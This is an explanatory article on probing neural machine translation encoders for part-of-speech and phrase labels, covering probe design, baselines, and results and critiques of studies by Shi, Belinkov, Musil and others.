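# Probing the encoder states of neural machine translation for part-of-speech and constituent labels

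## What is probed, and how does a probe work?

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network that learns to translate from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. The training data don't label parts of speech or mark phrase boundaries, but a good translation often depends on grammar. For example, English "walk" becomes *promenade* in French when it is a noun and a form of *marcher* when it is a verb. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight examined a translation network's internal vectors to find out whether the network learns something like parts of speech and phrases, and a line of experiments followed. Their method is called probing. A probe is a small classifier that receives the network's vector for a word and predicts a grammatical label for that word.

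### The translation model

The encoder of a neural machine translation network turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder produces the target sentence from those vectors, one word at a time.

The encoder first looks up each word in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every word in the vocabulary. Each embedding is usually a few hundred numbers long, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. At this point, "walk" has the same vector in every sentence. These input embeddings are layer 0.

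Context comes in with the recurrent layers. A recurrent layer goes through the sentence word by word. At word $t$ it computes a new vector from the word's input $x_t$ and from the vector it computed one word earlier:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on back, the vector $h_t$ can carry some information about every word from the start of the sentence up to word $t$. In most of the networks that researchers probed, $f$ is a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, whose internal gates regulate how much of the past to keep. Networks can also stack layers, so that the outputs of layer 1 become the inputs of layer 2. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) found that deep LSTMs clearly outperformed shallow ones, and they chose four layers. Many probing experiments use the same depth.

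An encoder state is the vector that one layer produces for one word (or piece of a word) in the context of its sentence. A four-layer encoder therefore produces 28 states for a seven-word sentence, in addition to the seven embeddings at layer 0.

A layer that runs from left to right has no access to later words. The bidirectional encoder in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) adds a second recurrent network that runs from right to left, and concatenates the two vectors for each word, $h_j = [\overrightarrow{h}_j; \overleftarrow{h}_j]$. Probing studies use both left-to-right and bidirectional encoders, and the difference matters for some labels.

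The same paper changed what the decoder receives. Sutskever and colleagues had handed it only the encoder's final state, 8,000 numbers for the whole sentence, however long. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected a bottleneck there and let the decoder draw on the states of all the source words through a mechanism called attention. For the $i$-th target word the decoder takes a weighted sum of the states,

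$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one and depend on how well source position $j$ matches what the decoder is about to produce. With attention, then, the state of each single source word feeds directly into the translation, which is a good reason to look for word-level grammar in it.

Newer systems use the Transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Its encoder has no recurrence. At every layer, each position takes a weighted sum over all positions of the layer below, so information can pass between any two words in a single step. A position code added to the embeddings supplies the word order. Residual connections add the input of each sub-layer to its output, which gives a word's own embedding a direct path to the higher layers.

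Early translation systems kept a list of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and replaced every other word with a marker for "unknown". *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) instead splits rare words into pieces using byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. After a few merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". The pieces need not mean anything. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "shooting", which is split into "sho" and "oting".

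The second is how to measure translation quality. *BLEU* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed the usual score, which is based on the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in human reference translations. It counts each reference word at most once, so an output of "the" seven times, against the reference "The cat is on the mat", earns 2/7 for single words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 1, though later papers mostly multiply it by 100, and it is not a percentage of correct sentences. In the original tests, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

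### The labels

The labels come from a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure. The best known for English is the Penn Treebank, which Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in *The Penn Treebank*, describe as the product of eight years of annotation, from 1989 to 1996. Here is a short sentence in its style, drawn as a tree on its side:

```
S
├─ NP
│  ├─ NP
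│  │  ├─ DT   The
│  │  └─ NN   walk
│  └─ PP
│     ├─ IN   through
│     └─ NP
│        ├─ DT   the
│        └─ NNS  woods
└─ VP
   ├─ VBD  tired
   └─ NP
      └─ PRP  us
```

S stands for a clause, NP for a noun phrase, PP for a prepositional phrase, and VP for a verb phrase. The label directly in front of each word is its part-of-speech (POS) tag: DT for a determiner, NN for a singular noun, IN for a preposition, NNS for a plural noun, VBD for a past-tense verb, and PRP for a personal pronoun. The full set has 36 POS tags and a dozen more for punctuation and currency signs.

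*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) also gives each word labels taken from the phrases above it in the parse tree. The first phrase above the word gives its parent label, the second its grandparent label and the third its great-grandparent label.

| Word | POS tag | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | DT | NP | NP | S |
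| walk | NN | NP | NP | S |
| through | IN | PP | NP | S |
| the | DT | NP | PP | NP |
| woods | NNS | NP | PP | NP |
| tired | VBD | VP | S | none |
| us | PRP | NP | VP | S |

"Walk" and "woods" are both nouns with the parent label NP, and their tags differ only in number. Only their grandparent and great-grandparent labels reflect their different places in the sentence. Higher labels generally depend on more of the sentence, because higher phrases span more words.

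POS tags also depend on context, though on less of it. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who describe the project's first three years, wanted each tag to reflect the word's function in its sentence wherever possible. So "walk" is NN above, VBP (a present-tense verb) in "They walk home" and VB (a base form) in "They want to walk". In the older Brown Corpus, on which they modelled their tags, both verbs are tagged VB.

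The example also shows that a left-to-right encoder's state can lack the information needed to identify a grandparent label. In "The walk tired us", the phrase above "walk" hangs directly from the clause, so the grandparent label is S. When a left-to-right encoder reaches "walk", it has read the same two words in both sentences, so its state is the same and no probe could use it to distinguish the two labels. Chang and Rafferty (2020), who probed encoders of this type in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, make the same point about quotations: in "[sentence], said Alex", the words that show the sentence is embedded come after it. A bidirectional encoder also reads the words that follow, so its state for "walk" can differ between the two sentences.

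Treebank labels are human judgments and contain some noise. The Penn Treebank annotators corrected the output of an automatic tagger, and in an early trial of that procedure, pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of the words. The last few points of accuracy below 100% are therefore hard to interpret for any tagger, including a probe.

### The recipe

The procedure varies little from paper to paper. The numbers in the steps below come from *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018).

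1. Train a translator on paired sentences. They used 2 million sentences from United Nations documents, with English as the source and a separate four-layer LSTM system for each target language.
2. Freeze it. From here on, none of its weights change.
3. Run labelled sentences through the encoder: about 38,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank, some 908,000 words with 34 different POS tags. The decoder has no role in this step.
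4. Save the state of every word at every layer, and pair it with the word's label.
5. Train a probe on these pairs, a separate one for each layer.
6. Apply the probe to sentences that it did not train on (here 2,300 sentences, about 54,000 words) and count how often it picks the right label.

Because the encoder's weights are frozen, the probe measures what the encoder has already learned from translation. If training on the labels could still change those weights, the encoder would learn to tag, and the result would instead show what the network can be taught.

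When the translator works on subwords, step 4 requires choosing how to represent a whole word, because "sho" and "oting" each have a state but "shooting" has only one tag. In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues tried two solutions. One averages the states of all the pieces. The other takes the state of the last piece or, in a bidirectional encoder, the forward state of the last piece and the backward state of the first, so that each direction has processed the entire word.

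The simplest probe is linear. For a state $h$ it computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per label. The probe computes each label's score by multiplying its row by $h$ and adding the label's constant from $b$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct label over the training words by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label.

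The other common design puts one hidden layer in between:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This small nonlinearity lets the probe pick up combinations of features that a linear probe would miss.

Probes vary widely in size. The linear probe of 2019 took 4,000 numbers per word, from all four layers and both directions at once, so with 42 English tags it had about 168,000 trainable weights. Among the probes with a hidden layer, the one from Blevins and colleagues had 300 hidden units, and those from the 2018 study of encoder layers and from Chang and Rafferty had 500. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used 1,000 hidden units on states of 1,000 numbers, so their POS probe had over a million weights, which is still small next to a translation model but not negligible. The 2019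 article gives the usual defence of the linear probe, that a stronger classifier raises all the accuracies but usually doesn't change which representation scores highest.

Whatever its size, the probe receives only the state of one word. A practical tagger would also use the neighbouring words, since "walk" is almost certainly a noun after "the". But a probe that also received "the" could make that prediction from the two words alone, so its success would be no evidence about the encoder. A probe that receives only the state of "walk" can benefit from "the" only if the encoder has already stored some information about "the" in that state.

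### What to compare the accuracy with

An accuracy of 90% means little on its own, because many words have only one possible part-of-speech tag. Probing papers therefore report a probe's accuracy alongside that of simpler predictors.

The weakest of these is the global majority baseline, which gives every word the most common label in the data. If that label is NN, the baseline labels only "walk" correctly in the sentence above.

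The most-frequent-tag baseline looks up each word separately and predicts the label that the word most often carries in the labelled training text. It handles "The", "through" and "us" correctly, but it can mislabel "walk", and "tired", which is often an adjective. For a word that never occurs in the training text, the baseline in the 2018 layer study predicts the most common label overall. The same lookup can predict phrase labels, but less accurately. In the data of Blevins and colleagues, it is right for 88% of POS tags but only 45% of great-grandparent labels, because a word's identity determines its part of speech much more than it determines the label of the third phrase above it.

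The remaining comparison is with standard word embeddings, which come from outside the translation model and give each word type one vector. Skip-gram learns these vectors by predicting the words that occur near a given word, GloVe fits them to counts of which words occur together, and fastText builds them from the letter sequences inside a word. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on these vectors and compares accuracies. The 2018 study trained 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the English side of its own translation data, matching the size of the translation model's embeddings.

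An encoder state differs from a standard embedding because it comes from training on translation and depends on the sentence. Layer 0 also comes from training on translation but does not depend on the sentence, so it is the natural baseline for separating the two differences.

A standard embedding is the same for "walk" in "The walk through the woods" and in "They walk home", so a probe on the embedding has to give both the same tag. Chang and Rafferty note that no deterministic model that knows only the current word can do better than the most-frequent-tag baseline. Strictly, this holds only when the label counts come from the test data. If they come from the training text, a probe on embeddings could still beat the baseline on words missing from the treebank, because the embeddings were learned from far more text and may have useful vectors for those words. Apart from such words, a probe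 that clearly beats the baseline must be using context.

If a probe labels new sentences accurately, researchers infer that the encoder state contains information about the label, because the probe receives only that state. If the probe also beats every baseline that depends on the word alone, they infer that some of this information concerns the context and that the encoder added it, since layer 0 has no information about context. Because the network was trained only on translation, they attribute the information to learning to translate. Later critics asked, among other things, whether the accuracy comes from the states or from the probe. The 2018 paper by Belinkov and colleagues openly assumes that the classifier's performance reflects how good the representation is for that task.

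## What did the first study of syntax in translation encoders find?

Before neural networks became standard in machine translation, many systems used parse trees of the source sentence, the target sentence or both. A neural translator receives only strings of words. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) asked whether a neural translator's encoder learns the grammar of the source language as a by-product of training on sentence pairs.

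The study's opening example concerns voice. The researchers trained an English-French translation network, ran 10,000 other English sentences through its encoder, and kept one vector of 1,000 numbers for each sentence. A logistic regression trained on 9,000 of these vectors classified the remaining 1,000 sentences as active or passive with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". The same procedure with an autoencoder, a network of the same design that learns to reproduce its English input instead of translating it, gave 82.7%.

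Sutskever and colleagues had earlier described the sentence vectors of a similar network as "relatively invariant" to active and passive voice, which seems to conflict with the French result. Both observations can be right, because the earlier one was based on a plot that reduced the vectors to two dimensions. A classifier that uses all 1,000 numbers may easily detect a distinction that is nearly invisible in such a plot.

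### Five networks and two bounds

The full study compares five networks, all with a two-layer LSTM encoder and decoder and 1,000 units per layer.

| Input | Output | Training pairs | BLEU | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 4 million | 24.6 | translator |
| English | German | 4 million | 12.6 | translator |
| English | the same sentence | 4 million | 89.1 | lower bound |
| English with its words permuted | the same permuted sentence | 4 million | 88.8 | lower bound |
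| English | parse tree | 8.2 million | none | upper bound |

Shi and colleagues left attention out of all the networks because they wanted the encoder's final state to summarise the whole sentence. With attention, the decoder could have gone back to the individual words. The translation models were not especially good. On English-French data from the same shared task, a single four-layer network by Sutskever and colleagues had reached a BLEU score of 30.6.

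The parser treats parsing as one more translation problem, an idea from Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*. They turned each tree into a sequence by walking through it from left to right, writing an opening bracket on entering a phrase and a closing bracket on leaving it. "The walk tired us" becomes:

```
(S (NP DT NN )NP (VP VBD (NP PRP )NP )VP )S
```

The usual score for a parser is labelled F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted phrases that are correct and the share of true phrases that the parser finds. A predicted phrase is correct if it has the right label and covers the right words. Vinyals and colleagues found that an LSTM without attention scored below 70 when trained on about 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, but 90.5 when trained on some seven million sentences, nearly all parsed by an existing program. Shi and colleagues therefore trained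 their parser on 162,000 treebank sentences and 8 million machine-parsed ones, and it scored 89.6.

The bounds were necessary because nobody knew what a good accuracy would be. A probe can predict some grammar even from an encoder that stores only the words. An autoencoder must store the words, but it can copy "walk" without representing whether it is a noun or a verb. The parser's encoder must supply whatever the decoder needs to write the tree. If the translation encoders score well above the autoencoders and close to the parser, that is evidence that translation training made grammar easier to read from the states. The permuted autoencoder is meant as an even lower bound, because scrambled sentences have no regular word order from which to learn syntax.

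### Predicting five labels

Three of the labels describe the whole sentence: its voice, its tense (past or non-past), and its top-level phrase sequence, which consists of the labels of the phrases directly under the sentence node. Shi and colleagues kept the 19 most frequent sequences, such as NP-VP, and put all others into a twentieth class. The other two labels describe single words. They are the word's POS tag, with 45 classes, and the label of the smallest phrase containing the word (the parent label from the previous section), with 24 classes. For example, "The walk through the woods tired us" is active and past tense, with the sequence NP-VP, and "woods" has the POS tag NNS and the phrase label NP.

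An LSTM layer computes two vectors at each word, the output $h_t$ and the cell state $c_t$, an internal memory that the gates update. Shi and colleagues probed the cell states. They predicted sentence labels from the cell state after the last word, which the decoder also receives, and word labels from the cell state just after the encoder read that word. They used a separate probe for each layer.

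The probe was a logistic regression. For labels with more than two classes, the researchers trained a separate regression to distinguish each class from all the others. To test whether a few units carry most of the information, they trained on all 1,000 units, dropped those with the smallest absolute weights, and repeated this until ten were left.

On voice and tense, the translation models and the parser reached about 95% accuracy, while both autoencoders did about as well as always guessing the more common class. On the other three labels, including POS and the smallest phrase, all five networks beat the global majority baseline, but the translation models were still far more accurate than the autoencoders. Results were similar whether the target language was French or German.

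The lower layer gave higher accuracy for POS tags and smallest phrases, while the upper layer gave higher accuracy for the sentence labels, most of all tense. Shi and colleagues took this to mean that the lower layer keeps local features and the upper layer holds more global and abstract ones. That is plausible, but with only two layers, the lower one may do better on word labels simply because it is closer to the word embeddings, and a word's identity already determines most of its grammatical properties.

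For voice and tense, the ten selected units were almost as good as all 1,000. For the labels with many classes they were much worse, but this alone is weak evidence that the information is spread out, because it is hard for a linear probe to separate 45 tags using only ten numbers. The parser is a better comparison, because keeping only ten units in its lower layer reduced POS accuracy much less than it did in the translators. Part-of-speech information therefore seems to be concentrated in a few units in the parser but spread over many in the translators.

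### How far the label results go

Encoders also store information unrelated to grammar, such as how many words they have read. *Neural sequence models* (Shi, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports that a weighted sum of the 1,000 cell values in a translation encoder's second layer predicts this number with an $R^2$ of 0.981. Ten well-chosen units give 0.958. A probe for a sentence label could therefore, in principle, be using sentence length as a cue.

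In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) doubted that Shi and colleagues had controlled for sentence length, or for verb forms that occur in both the training and test sentences. They rebuilt the tasks of predicting tense and the sequence of top-level phrases with equal numbers of each class, 100,000 training sentences, and no main-verb form shared between training and test. Sentence length alone was a poor cue, giving 56.5% accuracy on tense (chance is 50%) and 9.3% on phrase sequences (chance is 5%).

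The words themselves were a much better cue. Averaging the fastText embeddings of a sentence's words gave 89.1% on tense, about the same as the final states of the translation encoders probed (88.1% to 88.6%). This works because verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a probe can get tense right without knowing which verb is the main one. On phrase sequences, which are a better test of structure, the averaged embeddings reached 68.1% and the translation encoders about 81% to 82%.

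The lead over autoencoders also shrank in this retest, to about four points on tense and a little over three on phrase sequences. Some of the change may be due to the setup, because Conneau and colleagues used a probe with a hidden layer and gave all their encoders fixed fastText embeddings, which already contain information about tense. Still, the size of the gap in 2016 clearly depended on the networks, data and probe used.

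A more basic weakness of the word-level results is that the only simple baseline was the global majority. The most-frequent-tag baseline is much harder to beat, and when Chang and Rafferty later used it, their translation encoders scored slightly below it on POS tags. So beating the majority in 2016 was no evidence that the encoder had encoded a word's role in its sentence.

The comparison with the autoencoders is less vulnerable to this objection, since every encoder in it has to handle the same English vocabulary. But it supports a fairly modest conclusion, because a translation encoder could outperform the autoencoders just by giving all nouns similar vectors, whatever the sentence. This reading is consistent with Shi and colleagues' statement that the translation encoder tends to cluster words with similar POS and phrase labels.

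### Writing out the whole tree

A logistic regression picks one label from a fixed list, so it cannot produce a tree. For their other experiment, Shi and colleagues froze the encoder of a trained translator or autoencoder, attached a new decoder with random weights, and trained the decoder to write bracketed trees. They used the same 8.2 million parsed sentences that the parser had used. The decoder received only the encoder's final states, so all its information about a given sentence had to come from them.

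They tested on 2,416 sentences of the Penn Treebank. Besides labelled F1, they computed the tree edit distance, the fewest nodes one must delete, insert or rename to turn the predicted tree into the correct one.

| Encoder trained on | Labelled F1 | Sentences that F1 covers | Average tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 |
| Translation into German | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 |
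| Copying English | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 |
| Copying permuted English | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 |
| Parsing | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 |

The F1 scores in the table come from different sets of sentences. The decoder writes tags instead of words, and it can write more or fewer tags than the sentence has words. The standard scoring program rejects a tree of the wrong length, so F1 covers fewer than half of the test sentences for the translators, about a third for the autoencoders, and nearly all for the parser (third column). Comparing the translators' 80 with the parser's 90 therefore understates the gap, because the parser's score includes the long sentences that the other networks mostly failed on.

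Tree edit distance is the more reliable measure here because it requires only that a tree's brackets match, and at least 2,340 trees per network did. On this measure, the translators' scores are roughly 70% of the way from the plain autoencoder's to the parser's.

Shi and colleagues also compared the networks on the 569 sentences for which all of them produced a tree of the right length. These sentences are short, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 in the whole test set. On them the French encoder reached an F1 of 86.6, the German one 85.4, the plain autoencoder 70.9, the permuted one 58.7 and the parser 93.8. The order of the two translators is reversed from the earlier comparison, but both stay well ahead of the autoencoders, so their lead is not due to the networks being scored on different sentences. These F1 scores don't show how well a single vector preserves the phrases of longer sentences.

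The errors on the same 569 sentences show what syntactic information the translators' vectors fail to provide. An analysis program repaired each predicted tree step by step and sorted the errors by cause. For ten of the eleven causes, the translators' trees had around twice as many errors as the parser's. The exception was "sense confusion", where the main word of a phrase gets the wrong POS tag and the phrase is parsed incorrectly as a result. In one example, the decoder tagged "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and the prepositional phrase disappeared from the tree. The parser made 0.057 such errors per sentence, while the French encoder's trees had almost one per sentence, more than 16 times as many. This was the French encoder's most frequent kind of error.

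Tagging accuracy was 87.1% for the French encoder and 96.0% for the parser. Shi and colleagues concluded that the translators' vectors hold a lot of syntax but miss subtle details of this kind. Some of the wrong tags may have little to do with syntax. The new decoder doesn't receive the words themselves, so if the sentence vector doesn't preserve "beyond", the decoder has to predict the tag without knowing the word.

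### How much of the tree comes from the decoder?

The tree decoder has about 16 million recurrent weights in its two layers and was trained on millions of trees, so it can learn what English trees generally look like regardless of what the encoder provides. The logistic regression for POS tags has only about 45,000 weights. The permuted autoencoder's F1 of 47 gives a rough idea of how well the decoder can score using this general knowledge and some memory of the words.

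Shi and colleagues raised this problem and wrote that, because the decoder is highly non-linear, they would draw conclusions from comparisons with the bounds as well as from the absolute scores. The comparison with the autoencoders works well because all the frozen encoders got the same kind of decoder and the same training trees, so the difference between 80 and 59 has to come from the encoders. The comparison with the parser is less reliable. Its encoder and decoder trained together and could adapt to each other, which may explain part of its lead.

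They also noted that one could get a tree from an autoencoder's vector by using its own decoder to reproduce the sentence and then running an ordinary parser on it. The autoencoder had a BLEU score of 89, so most of the sentence would come back intact, and the parser they had used to label their training data scores 92.1. The resulting trees might well be better than any the new decoder got from the translators. But they argued that this method destroys the arrangement of the vectors, and they wanted to test whether sentences with similar syntax lie close together in the vector space.

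If the autoencoder's vector contains nearly the whole sentence, it also contains nearly everything needed to parse it, so its low F1 can't mean that the information is gone. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues go too far when they say that a score below the parser's shows that the encoder has lost syntactic information. The scores measure how easily one kind of decoder can turn a vector into a tree, so they support the narrower claim that translation training made this much easier than copying did.

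Later work removed the powerful decoder. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) used only linear classifiers on the frozen states of each pair of neighbouring words. The classifiers predict the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words, how deep that phrase lies compared with the one for the previous pair, and the label of any phrase that consists of a single word. These predictions are enough to rebuild the tree. The rebuilt trees had a labelled F1 of 82.6 with RoBERTa, a Transformer pretrained on unlabelled text, and 51.4 with a Transformer whose weights were random. The classifiers were trained on only 38,000 sentences, but they had an easier starting point than the 2016 decoder because they could use the states of all the words rather than one vector for the sentence.

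Much of the work on extracting trees has since turned to dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on and have no phrase labels. A structural probe learns a linear transformation of the states that makes the distance between two words' vectors match their distance in the tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses such probes on language models and scores them by the share of correct links they recover. This method gives less detail about phrases. Arps and colleagues calculated that dependency trees of Penn Treebank sentences preserve only 54% of the word groups in the constituent trees.

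## How well do encoder states predict part of speech, compared with word embeddings?

Shi and colleagues compared their POS accuracies only with the global majority baseline, so their results don't show whether encoder states do better than standard word embeddings or a list that gives each word its usual tag. Belinkov and colleagues made both comparisons for English in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Tags predicted from the encoder states were about five percentage points more accurate than those predicted from the embeddings, and as accurate as those from the list.

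### The main comparison

The researchers trained five models to translate the same English sentences, each into a different language (Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese). Each model read whole words from left to right and used attention. To get an upper bound, the researchers also trained a network of the same general type to turn English sentences directly into sequences of POS tags.

| What predicts the tag | POS accuracy (%) |
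|---|---|
| Probe on skip-gram embeddings | 87.1 |
| Probe on layer 0 | 87.9 |
| Probe on layer 1 | 92.0 |
| Probe on layer 2 | 91.7 |
| Probe on layer 3 | 91.8 |
| Probe on layer 4 | 91.9 |
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 91.95 |
| Network trained to tag | 95.55 |

The figures for layers 0 to 4 are averages over the five target languages.

The probe on layer 1 is 4.9 points more accurate than the probe on skip-gram embeddings. Layer 0 already has 0.8 points of this lead, so that part comes from learning the embeddings through translation. The other 4.1 points appear between layer 0 and layer 1, where the encoder adds context. On the 54,000 test words, the skip-gram probe makes about 7,000 mistakes and the layer 1 probe about 4,300.

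The most-frequent-tag baseline also makes about 4,300 mistakes. Accuracy for single target languages ranges from 90.5% (layer 4, Chinese) to 92.5% (layer 4, French), so even the best state beats the baseline, which ignores the surrounding words, by only about half a point. With a tenth of the translation data (200,000 sentence pairs), layer 4 accuracy falls to between 87.4% and 90.0%, below the baseline for every target language.

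The encoder states may contain more than each word's usual tag, even though they tie with the list in accuracy. The 4.1-point gain from layer 0 to layer 1 is a better measure of what the first layer adds, because layer 0 has no context and the two probes had the same design, training words and labels. The first layer makes up for the embeddings at layer 0, whose accuracy is about four points below the list's, and it is this lower accuracy that needs explaining.

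### How can an embedding lose to a lookup table?

Belinkov and colleagues concluded from the low scores of skip-gram and layer 0 that embeddings without context are poor representations for POS tagging. But lack of context can't explain why these embeddings score below the baseline, because the baseline is a lookup table with one tag per word and doesn't use context either. If every word had its own vector, and the probe could assign any tag to any vector, the probe could match the baseline's score by reproducing the table.

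One obstacle is that the translators' vocabulary comes from UN documents, while the treebank text comes from the Wall Street Journal, which is full of company names and financial terms. A word-based translator gives all words outside its vocabulary the same "unknown" vector, so at layer 0 the probe has to give them all the same tag. The lookup table is built from the treebank's training sentences and has an entry for every word in them.

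As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 8% of the test words are unknown to the translator, that the table tags 90% of them correctly, and that the probe's single answer is right for 40% of them. The probe then loses 0.08 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 4 percentage points, which is about the size of the real shortfall at layer 0. The layer study doesn't give the true share of unknown words, but 8% is plausible. In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues report an out-of-vocabulary rate of 6.9% for an English corpus of the same newspaper text, annotated with a different kind of syntactic label.

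The other obstacle is the probe, which computes all its answers with one set of weights, whereas a table stores a separate answer for each word. The probe therefore tends to give the same tag to words with similar vectors. Skip-gram gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which may well include "walk", "walks" and "walked", yet the Penn Treebank gives these words different tags. The training procedure also discouraged memorising. Dropout switched off a random half of the hidden units at each step, and the researchers kept the version of the probe that did best on sentences held out from training.

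For words missing from the treebank's training sentences, the table can only guess the most common tag. In this study, that evidently lowered its accuracy less than the translator's limited vocabulary and the probe's limits lowered the embeddings' accuracy.

If vocabulary is the main obstacle, the gap should close when the lookup table has the same limited vocabulary. When Zhang and Bowman restricted the table to the translator's 50,000 words and treated all others as one unknown word, layer 0 and the baseline tied at close to 90%.

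Embeddings also do well when every word in the test has its own vector. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) compared Czech embeddings from several translation networks with skip-gram embeddings trained on the Czech half of the same data. Musil excluded word forms that can have more than one part of speech, leaving 21,882 forms in ten classes such as noun, verb and adverb. The probe was tested with ten-fold cross-validation, so no test form appeared in its training data and a lookup table built from the training forms would be useless.

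The skip-gram embeddings reached 95.0%. Input embeddings from the encoders reached 94.7% for an LSTM without attention, 96.2% for a recurrent network with attention and 96.4% for a Transformer. Each figure has a margin of one to two points, so they are practically equal. The task is easier than Penn Treebank tagging because it has only ten classes and no ambiguous words, and it weights rare and common words equally. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that embeddings represent part of speech poorly. Not every kind of training produces this information, however. The same probe failed to learn the task at all from the embeddings of a network that Musil had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

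Musil then used principal component analysis to examine how the vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the encoder of the LSTM translator, verbs lie towards one end of the first direction and nouns towards the other. Retraining the network from different random weights gave the same pattern. In the skip-gram vectors, the first directions are largely unrelated to part of speech, and nouns and verbs separate only along the third to fifth.

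The separation was even clearer in embeddings from the decoder, which has to produce grammatical Czech. Musil concluded that part of speech matters more for translation than for skip-gram's task, and that the translation model therefore represents it more directly. That may be right, although a prominent direction does not prove that the network relies on it. The comparison shows that a probe can reach nearly the same accuracy on two sets of vectors that are organised very differently.

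### What context adds

POS tags, too, can depend on later words, which a left-to-right encoder has not yet read. "I know that man" and "I know that people walk" begin with the same three words, but "that" is a determiner (DT) in the first and introduces a clause (IN) in the second.

Belinkov and colleagues also ran the layer study with a bidirectional encoder. Layer 0 stayed at 87.9% because it contains no context in either case. Layer 1 rose from 92.0% to 93.3%, and the higher layers scored between 92.8% and 93.2%. Layer 1 beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 1.35 points, or roughly 700 of the 54,000 test words. That is a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and the network trained to tag.

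Some of the gain from context may come from words outside the translator's vocabulary. At layer 0, all these unknown words have the same vector. At layer 1, the state of an unknown word after "the" can differ from that of an unknown word after "will", which helps the probe tell nouns from verbs. The rise from layer 0 to layer 1 therefore doesn't only measure how well the encoder distinguishes the noun and verb uses of a known word like "walk".

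The same study included a second task with 66 semantic tags, which mark finer differences in meaning. The word "herself" has the same POS tag in "She taught herself chess" and "She herself taught chess", but its semantic tag is reflexive in the first and emphatic in the second.

| | POS tags (%) | Semantic tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 91.95 | 82.0 |
| Skip-gram embeddings | 87.1 | 81.1 |
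| Layer 0 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Layer 1, left to right | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Layer 4, left to right | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Layer 4, bidirectional | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Network trained to tag | 95.55 | 91.4 |

Layer 1 beats the baseline by 5.8 points on semantic tags but only ties with it on POS tags. Context helps more with semantic tags, but this explains only part of the contrast. From layer 0 to layer 1, accuracy rises by 6.0 points for semantic tags and 4.1 for POS tags, a difference of 1.9. Most of the contrast arises because layer 0 is only 0.2 points below the baseline on semantic tags but about 4 points below it on POS tags. The tie on POS tags therefore reflects the embeddings and the vocabulary as much as the encoder.

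The bidirectional encoder also slightly outperforms the network trained to predict semantic tags, so that network's score is a useful reference point but not a true upper bound.

### Words or characters as input

A study of languages with richer word forms than English gives stronger evidence that unknown words make the states worse at predicting part of speech. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained attention-based two-layer LSTM translators on transcripts of TED talks. They built a word-based and a character-based version of each translator. The word-based version looks up an embedding for each word, as before. The character-based version computes a word's input vector from its letters, using a small network that scans for patterns up to six characters long, so it can produce a separate vector for a word it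 has never encountered.

They also used two sources of labels. One was hand-tagged text from the Arabic Treebank and the German Tiger corpus. The other was the output of existing tagging programs run on the translation data.

| Translation | Source of tags | Word input (%) | Character input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | treebank | 80.3 | 93.7 |
| Arabic to English | automatic | 89.6 | 95.4 |
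| German to English | treebank | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| German to English | automatic | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| French to English | automatic | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| Czech to English | automatic | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The Czech scores are low partly because the Czech tag set has 368 tags, against 33 for French and 54 for German.

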